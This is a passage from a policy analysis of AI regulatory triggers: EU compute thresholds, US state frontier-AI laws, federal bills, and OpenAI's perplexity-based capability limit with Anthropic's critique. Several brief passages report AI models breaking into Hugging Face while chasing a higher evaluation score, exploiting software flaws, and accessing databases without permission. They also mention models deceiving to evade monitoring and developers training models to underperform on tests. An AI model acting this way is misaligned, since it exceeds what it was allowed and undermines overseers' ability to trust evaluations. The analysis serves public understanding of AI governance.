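*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by April 2025, and only two had used more than 10²⁶. It warns that these counts don't translate directly into the number of models the Act covers. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies the new rules would affect. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

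The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models in the category, subject to trade-secret protection. Yet when enforcement began in August 2026, the Irish research group AIAL was still inferring from size and technical advances which OpenAI models belonged in it (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

Checking the compute is even harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to verify that a company had reported its training compute accurately or disclosed every training run. A regulator can ask for records, but it relies on the company to keep and supply them honestly.

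The European Commission has the legal power to evaluate models itself, which it set out in more detail in a 2026 regulation, and its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff that summer (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If dozens of developers argued that their models were not really advanced, a team that size would struggle to test them all.

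### What the compute number misses

Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, and only by the standards of 2024. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways developers can build a capable model while staying under the compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using more computation each time the model answers.

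The Commission's guidelines address some of this. Developers can compress a large model by training a small one on its outputs or by storing its parameters less precisely. Officials count the original's compute too when they decide whether the compressed model is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Otherwise a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, compress it with little compute and report only the compute used for compression.

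As a rough guide, companies that modify someone else's model also take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute (Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). If they can't find out the original figure and the model already counts as a systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵. The limit is sensible for a single modification, but three companies in a row could each add 30% and roughly double the total compute without any of them reaching it.

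The larger gap is that the Act's number leaves out inference, the computation spent when a model is in use. A model can perform better by writing out longer reasoning, or by trying a problem hundreds of times and keeping the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times more computation per answer. The first model was trained with a tenth of the computation that triggers the presumption, yet it matches a model trained with 100 times that amount.

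That example is an illustration, not a measurement. In 2025, many of these techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point. The extra computation also costs money for every answer, so a developer may not offer it to millions of users. That limit gives some protection against widespread misuse, but very little against a state or criminal gang that needs only one successful attack.

The same paper suggests a high compute threshold for all models and a much lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them make good use of long reasoning. This would have worked well a few years ago, but nearly every leading developer now trains its models to reason at length. The lower threshold would probably apply to most of them, and far more companies would have to notify the Commission.

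*Beyond Training* also criticises the exemptions for models that a company uses only internally. These exemptions make the problem worse. OpenAI was worried about Astra's abilities weeks before the public could use the model, and a company could in principle use such a model internally without ever releasing it.

The compute threshold still has some use. Very few organisations can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and a regulator with 36 evaluators needs some way to decide whom to question first. But a model below the threshold may be dangerous, and many models above it are now well behind the most capable ones.

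### Should the number go up or down?

The Act requires the Commission to change the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but contains no formula for the new one. The Commission can make the change by delegated act, a way of amending details of a law without passing a new one. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three months (European Union rules on delegated acts, as amended in 2026).

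It isn't even clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. If training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the threshold would now have to be 64 to 125 times higher, or roughly 10²⁷ operations, to stay in the same position relative to the largest models. But if better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a threshold meant to mark the ability that a 10²⁵-operation model had then should now be eight times lower, at about 1.25 × 10²⁴.

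Both calculations follow from reasonable aims. The compute threshold should rise if systemic risk comes from being among the most advanced models, as the legal definition implies. It should fall if the risk comes from a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a weapon, because the weapon remains just as deadly when better models appear. Raising the threshold means treating abilities that were dangerous last year as ordinary, which is justified only if society has since become better at defending itself.

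France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to spare local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the presumption of systemic risk would have applied to two publicly available models in April 2025 instead of about 30.

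The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. In an internal note in early 2026, it prioritised the compute review but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). That order is worrying because a higher compute threshold would leave more models to the Commission's judgement, which those criteria are supposed to guide. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, which remained 10²⁵ in late July.

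An automatic formula, such as setting the limit at a tenth of the largest known training run, would avoid the wait. But a company planning a six-month run wouldn't know whether a rival's larger run would raise the limit in the meantime, and the rival might keep its run secret.

### Measuring capability directly

The alternative is to make the legal test usable without the compute number. The Commission's research service published six outside studies on how to classify models (AI Watch, 2025). In one of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested combining a model's scores on several general benchmarks into one measure. The benchmarks include university-level questions, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

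Their method relies on the fact that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. A statistical technique called principal components analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures how models differ. The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as well as it would count as having high-impact capabilities. (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes this choice as one for the enforcement authority, based on legal, policy and risk considerations.)

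A capability test would detect a small but capable model that the compute number misses. The threshold would stay at one level of ability if the regulator kept the same reference model, or move with the leading models if it replaced the reference every year. Either way, someone would have to settle the disagreement about which models the Act is meant to cover, which everyone has been able to postpone by relying on the compute number.

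The measure has practical problems too. Leading models already get nearly full marks on several of the proposed benchmarks, so the regulator would have to keep finding harder ones. A developer could train a model to do slightly worse on the tests. General ability is also an imperfect guide to particular dangers, since two models with the same overall score may differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network.

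Another of the six studies proposes considering a model's reach, or how widely people use it. A mediocre model with 500 million users may do more harm than a brilliant one with a thousand. But CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that this could bring many more companies under the rules and would require regulators to become experts in subjects such as bias and misinformation. Measuring reach would also do little about a model that is dangerous before release.

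### The start date that moved

The Act's rules for "high-risk" AI apply to systems used for certain purposes, however much compute went into them. Some are stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and others are parts of products such as medical devices. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to change those dates.

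Lawmakers set those dates expecting standards bodies and national authorities to be ready. The Act's requirements are broad, such as adequate human oversight, and technical standards are supposed to explain what a company must do to meet them. The standards and many of the national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

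The Commission proposed replacing the fixed dates with a condition. Once it confirmed that standards or other adequate help were available, the rules would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for AI in products. Without that confirmation, the rules would still start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Both sides can appeal to legal certainty. With a fixed date, a company knows when it must comply, but if the standards aren't ready, it doesn't know what complying means. A small manufacturer might pay consultants to interpret "adequate" oversight, then have to redesign its product when the standard comes out. Under the Commission's plan, companies would at least have had instructions before the duty began.

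But a company can't plan a product launch around a date that depends on a committee finishing its work and on officials declaring it good enough. Six months is a short time to redesign and retest a medical or hiring system. The condition would also have rewarded delay, because industry experts help write the standards and some of their employers would gain from a later start. The final dates limited that problem, but they also meant that companies had to plan for a start date that could vary by more than a year.

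Parliament and the Council preferred certainty about the date, so they dropped the condition and adopted the Commission's final dates as a "fixed timeline" (Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*). Stand-alone systems got sixteen extra months and AI in products got twelve. The new law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline (Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*).

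A fixed start date gives companies certainty only if lawmakers keep to it. For eight months, they didn't know whether their duties would begin in August. Companies that bet on a delay were right and may well bet on another in 2027, while those that spent money to be ready on time gained little from it. Under the new law, the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in good time, but it has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first rules apply.

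The sixteen-month delay also gave companies more time to put systems on the market before the rules start. Those systems are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design, and a company that has lawfully sold one unit by the start date can keep selling the same model. A manufacturer could therefore rush out a single unit in November 2027 and avoid the rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

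Neither version tied the start date to how dangerous AI had become. The Commission's condition measured whether the regulators were ready, so the rules would have started no sooner if hiring software had suddenly become much more powerful while the standards committee was still debating.

The same law addressed one new danger quickly by banning AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after lawmakers signed the law. Such a near date can work because a ban on an identifiable product needs less technical preparation than a broad duty to manage risks.

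### Which trigger to use

| Test | Calendar date | Compute number | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company tell in advance? | Yes, unless lawmakers move it | Usually | Often only after training |
| Can an outsider check? | Yes | Only with company records | Only with access to the model |
| How could a company avoid it? | Sell one unit early | Train less and spend more on each answer | Do badly on the tests |
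| How can officials update it? | New legislation | Delegated act | Delegated act for the benchmarks |

The calendar date does best on the four tests but tracks risk worst. A capability test tracks risk best if it measures dangerous capabilities. The EU's definition doesn't quite do that, because it compares models with the most advanced ones, and a model that falls behind them can still do as much damage as before. Compute is the best compromise for deciding who must notify the regulator, provided the regulator then examines what the models can do.

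The legal power to update a trigger mattered less than the willingness to use it. Changing the high-risk dates required new legislation and took eight months. The Commission can change the compute number with just a delegated act, but it still hadn't adopted one a year after governments began pressing for the change. Companies facing an imminent deadline had a reason to demand a postponement, whereas an outdated number creates no comparable urgency.

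Each trigger also relies on a different forecast and fails if that forecast is wrong. The original dates for the high-risk rules depended on standards being ready within about two years. The compute threshold depends on danger continuing to require large training runs, and the EU's capability test depends on danger coming from the most advanced models. Both of these last two forecasts could fail if someone improved an older model with little extra compute.

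## Frontier AI laws and bills in the United States

The US Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI. The states, however, had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 by July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Three of those laws, in California, New York and Illinois, apply to developers of the most powerful models. Like the EU's law, they use training compute as a criterion, but they also use the developer's revenue, and they leave the capability test to the developer.

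### One set of definitions in three states

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the first version of RAISE covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it only on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment, which became law in March 2026, aligned the act with California's law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". Illinois used the same template for its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

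All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to an existing model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. It is a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

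The duties concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
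- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in share prices. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so if a model helped criminals rob 1,000 firms of $2 million each, the $2 billion in damage would probably not be a catastrophe in the legal sense. The definitions in the other two laws are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

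Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally, normally every three months. This covers a gap in the EU's law, which has exemptions for models that a company never releases. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a shorter report and disclose serious incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

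The three laws differ in some of the details:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Exemption for university research | No | Yes | No |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

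New York's law also applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this restriction may help the law survive a claim that it unconstitutionally interferes with interstate commerce.

### What the developer decides for itself

A company with $2 billion in revenue that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would know before starting that SB 53 will apply. It would have to write down how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, how it will test for that, and what it will do about the results. The law doesn't define how capable that is, so one developer could act when a model gives amateurs useful advice about pathogens, while another could wait until a model can guide them through every step in the laboratory, and both would comply.

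This arrangement separates two questions that the EU's law combines. The size rule determines, early and fairly clearly, who has to answer to the state. The capability rule sets when stricter safeguards are required, and the people who write it know the most about the model and can revise the rule quickly, but they also have the most to lose from a strict one.

Bailey compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and argues that they are right to start with compulsory transparency when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. There was also a political reason to start there. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviews American and foreign proposals up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. OpenAI has endorsed the three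 laws as the basis for a de facto national standard.

Unlike voluntary policies, the laws make a developer's published promises enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. But the developer can still change the framework. To drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, a company would only have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes it riskier to break a promise quietly, but only slightly harder to rewrite one openly. It may also encourage companies to write vague promises, since it is easier to prove that a company missed a precise threshold than that it misjudged a loose one.

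The $1 million fine is also small, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), Illinois can charge up to $3 million for repeated violations, which the same company would earn in about half an hour. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents.

Enforcement also depends on detecting violations, and the law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its framework. California legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030, but according to a State Assembly committee, they dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. Illinois will be the first state to require such audits.

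Auditors under the Illinois law will check whether developers comply with their own policies, Fortune (2026) reports, so a company with a lax policy could get a perfect result. Audits would still catch the simplest kind of cheating, publishing one policy and following another. But the audit duty doesn't start until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably have arrived by then. The law uses size to decide which companies to audit, but its fixed start date depends on a forecast of AI progress.

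### Who can change the numbers

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check. These requirements closely match two of the four tests of legal certainty. The statute doesn't require the department to consider how easily a developer could stay under the threshold without making its AI any safer.

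The department can only advise. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly report, so changing the number requires another bill. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), though that kind of power doesn't normally extend to rewriting a law's thresholds.

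European officials have not settled whether to raise or lower their compute threshold. California's statute favors raising the state's own threshold, because it directs the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the states' threshold may soon cover as many models as the EU's did in early 2025. A department that followed this instruction literally might then recommend a threshold closer to 10²⁷.

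That would be a mistake if models behind the frontier had become dangerous. Critics of compute thresholds, whose case the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises, worry about this. California's legislators acknowledged the possibility in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law depends on the forecast that, for now, the worst dangers will come from the largest models, and legislators rarely state such a forecast so openly.

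### Regulating companies instead of models

The $500 million revenue test is a partial step towards regulating companies based on their size and the scale of their AI work, regardless of what any single model took to train. Legislators could, for example, cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A good reason to base a legal threshold on a company's total spending is that compute is hard to assign to individual models when developers build them from one another, and a threshold based on training compute misses the compute used to generate answers. Total spending includes the cost of both. Accountants already audit that figure, and a company usually knows roughly what it will spend next year.

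Many safeguards also apply to the whole company rather than to a single model. The same guards, networks and vetting procedures protect all of its model weights. Employees who want to report a danger need protection from their employer whichever model is involved. If the danger comes from a half-trained model unknown to the public, as with OpenAI's Astra, a regulator that already supervises the company doesn't have to wait until the model is finished and can be classified.

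Revenue is a poor test of which companies to cover, though. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would not count as "large" under SB 53 unless its affiliates had enough revenue. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer whose 2027 revenue passed $500 million in early February would not become "large" until January 2028, eleven months later. At METR's 4.3-month doubling time, the length of software task that AI can complete would grow nearly sixfold in that time. A test based on planned spending would avoid both problems.

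No company-based test would cover a small group that made a dangerous model by modifying someone else's. This may matter little for the next year or two, because only a few rich companies can build the most capable models. It matters more on a long timeline, because the falling cost of copying AI capabilities, which Sytsma described, lets more people create the same danger while the list of regulated companies stays short. Company-based rules would give society time to prepare for that, but society would still need to use that time to prepare.

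### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) examined how California was putting that approach into practice. In what the paper calls an evidence dilemma, governments that act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use.

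In the year after SB 53 passed, some of the dangers it describes occurred. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They call the law a critical first step, but say that California needs better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents and a way to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

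Their judgement deserves some weight, but they are not complete outsiders. Since finishing the work, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the reports, and an advisory group member has joined OpenAI.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 may therefore not have required a report when OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face in July 2026.

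This is a strange trigger for a law meant to supply early evidence, because it is set at the level of harm itself and allows no time for officials to respond.

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the recommendations, which came out on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them write their own. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and release. Companies would report more incidents and would need a verified way to shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown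 in an emergency, and could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

This approach would reverse much of the trade-off in SB 53. Every developer would know that the law covered it, but would have to wait for the state to specify the standards and could not predict when an official would declare an emergency. In exchange, the state could act on a danger that no company had included in its framework.

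The power to cap self-improvement needs careful definition. The announcement describes a model that "can design its own successor without human input". If the power applied only to such models, a company might avoid it by having one engineer approve each design, even after nearly all the acceleration had happened. Eight days before the recommendations appeared, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI research, though people were still heavily involved in its research. The recommendations also call for transparency about automated research, which would give the state an earlier signal if paired with a stated level at which officials must respond.

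Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and it took effect the following January. On the same timetable, the new legislation would take effect in January 2028, unless legislators make it effective immediately.

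### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Several proposals would apply nationwide, and they differ mostly in how much has to go wrong before anyone must stop. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine AI companies and their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage.

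California's SB 53 uses nearly the same numbers to define the disasters that a company must plan for well in advance, even if they are unlikely. Under Anthropic's bill, the government may step in only when the risk of a disaster on that scale is imminent, which is much harder to show than that it is foreseeable.

A developer could not know before training whether a judge would later find its model that dangerous, but it could be fairly confident that this would not happen. Blocking orders would be rare, and a company could contest the evidence, which is valuable protection against an official who dislikes the company or misunderstands the technology.

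If progress were fast, the trigger would probably act too late. The main source of delay would be evidence, since courts can issue emergency orders within days. Anthropic couldn't establish how dangerous its own models were in biology, and government lawyers, working from outside the company, would have to prove more than Anthropic could. OpenAI's evidence about Astra was much clearer, so the bill might work better for hacking than for biology.

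The bill's periodic evaluations could provide some warning, but a worrying result would not by itself stop anything. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The details matter because a federal law that replaced SB 53's early duties with a late power to block would leave a gap before that power applied.

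### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that takes nearly the opposite approach. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

Listing precursors is sensible because the ban has to apply before anyone builds a superintelligent system and finds out only by testing it. Developers can read the list before they start building a model, though they may not be able to predict whether it will have a listed trait. They would get much better notice from traits that depend on how engineers build a system than from traits that depend on what the system turns out to be able to do. The penalty for guessing wrong would be severe, so cautious companies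 would avoid building anything close to what the list prohibits, which the sponsors would presumably welcome.

The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. If that is right, the list of traits would not work as a trigger, because a capability rule that current models already meet takes effect on the day the law does, whatever happens to AI afterwards. The ban would then work like a date-based rule, as the pause does.

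The bill would act early enough on almost any timeline, provided Congress passed it in time. Its weakness is that on long timelines, the country would give up years of useful AI for protection it didn't yet need. Supporters could reply that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that the harm from waiting is small compared with losing control of it. Because this argument rests on the size of the possible loss, someone who accepts it would support the ban even if they thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive early. The list also has to be right about which traits appear first. If superintelligence arrived without any of them appearing beforehand, only the pause would help.

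In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would need its own trigger, and as with California's proposed cap, it would be difficult to decide how much human involvement is enough.

### The White House's Joint Commitment

In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path towards a standard for industry self-regulation. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

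A voluntary commitment leaves almost no doubt about which companies it covers, since it covers those that sign. But a reckless company need not sign, and a signatory can leave when the commitment becomes inconvenient.

A voluntary promise can take effect quickly. OpenAI paused work on Astra within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, much faster than any court or legislature would have acted. Anthropic dropped its own promise because it feared careless rivals, and a joint promise might reduce that fear if each company believed the others would keep it. But a promise that companies can abandon is least reliable when progress is fast, because a company could then lose its place among the leaders by delaying a few months.

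California's law could make such a promise somewhat more binding. If a large developer included the promise in its published safety framework, the state could fine the developer for breaking it. The developer could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and explain why.

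## A proposed limit on model capability measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading AI companies make a joint promise. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how far it exceeds human ability. Companies could raise these "evolving" limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

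Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they don't specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should eventually exceed people.

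In a short comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that companies can raise could still stop a company that lacks adequate safeguards. Whether it would depends on details that Altman and Brockman left out.

### How perplexity works

They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

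A language model reads a text one word or word-piece at a time, and gives a probability to everything that could come next. To measure perplexity, researchers take the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, average their negative logarithms, and take the exponential of the result:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as a uniform guess among eight pieces. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

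Suppose the text is "the cat sat", and a model gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.16, which average 2.08, and the exponential of 2.08 gives a perplexity of 8. Suppose another model predicts the phrase letter by letter and gives it the same total probability, 1/512. The phrase has nine letters, ignoring spaces, so the average is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. The two models predict the phrase equally well, but their perplexities differ because one is averaged over words and the other over letters.

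Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of pieces, but the choice of text is harder to correct for. A half-written line of computer code is usually easier to complete than a line of poetry, so scores on the two aren't comparable. OpenAI has tested its models on its own internal code since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). It keeps this code out of training so that models can't memorise it. But because the code is private, other companies can't test their models on it.

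OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. The table gives OpenAI's figures as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The abilities matched to those figures come from *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the essay.

| Loss | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
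| 0.91 | 2.48 | Effective step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Large advances in hacking and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative abilities, still unknown |

These differences look tiny. The typical probability given to the correct piece rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that solved open problems.

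### The case for it

Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, but a model can almost always get slightly better at predicting a text. The test is also cheap and far quicker than a laboratory trial, since the model only has to read the text.

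A developer can also track the score during training and forecast its final value. If the limit were a loss of 0.70, the developer could stop a training run as the model approached it. Capability tests, which usually compare finished or nearly finished models, gave OpenAI little warning of Astra.

Perplexity may also be a better basis for a limit than training compute. It reflects improvements in efficiency, so a limit based on it would still cover capable models trained with less compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figures include everything that California's SB 53 counts, some of the most capable models in the world are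 not "frontier models" under that law.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. A colleague was unsure perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone.

### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI's openness and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

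One is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't register what the model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the reply, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
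| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also objected that companies could change the score by arranging training differently or changing the format of the test. For example, if the limit were based on how well a model predicts code, a developer might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. The model would score worse and stay within the limit, but could end up just as good at hacking.

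His third objection was that companies unable to improve pretraining beyond a certain point would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. Rewarding a model for results can teach it to get them in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Capability might then jump as soon as the limit was raised.

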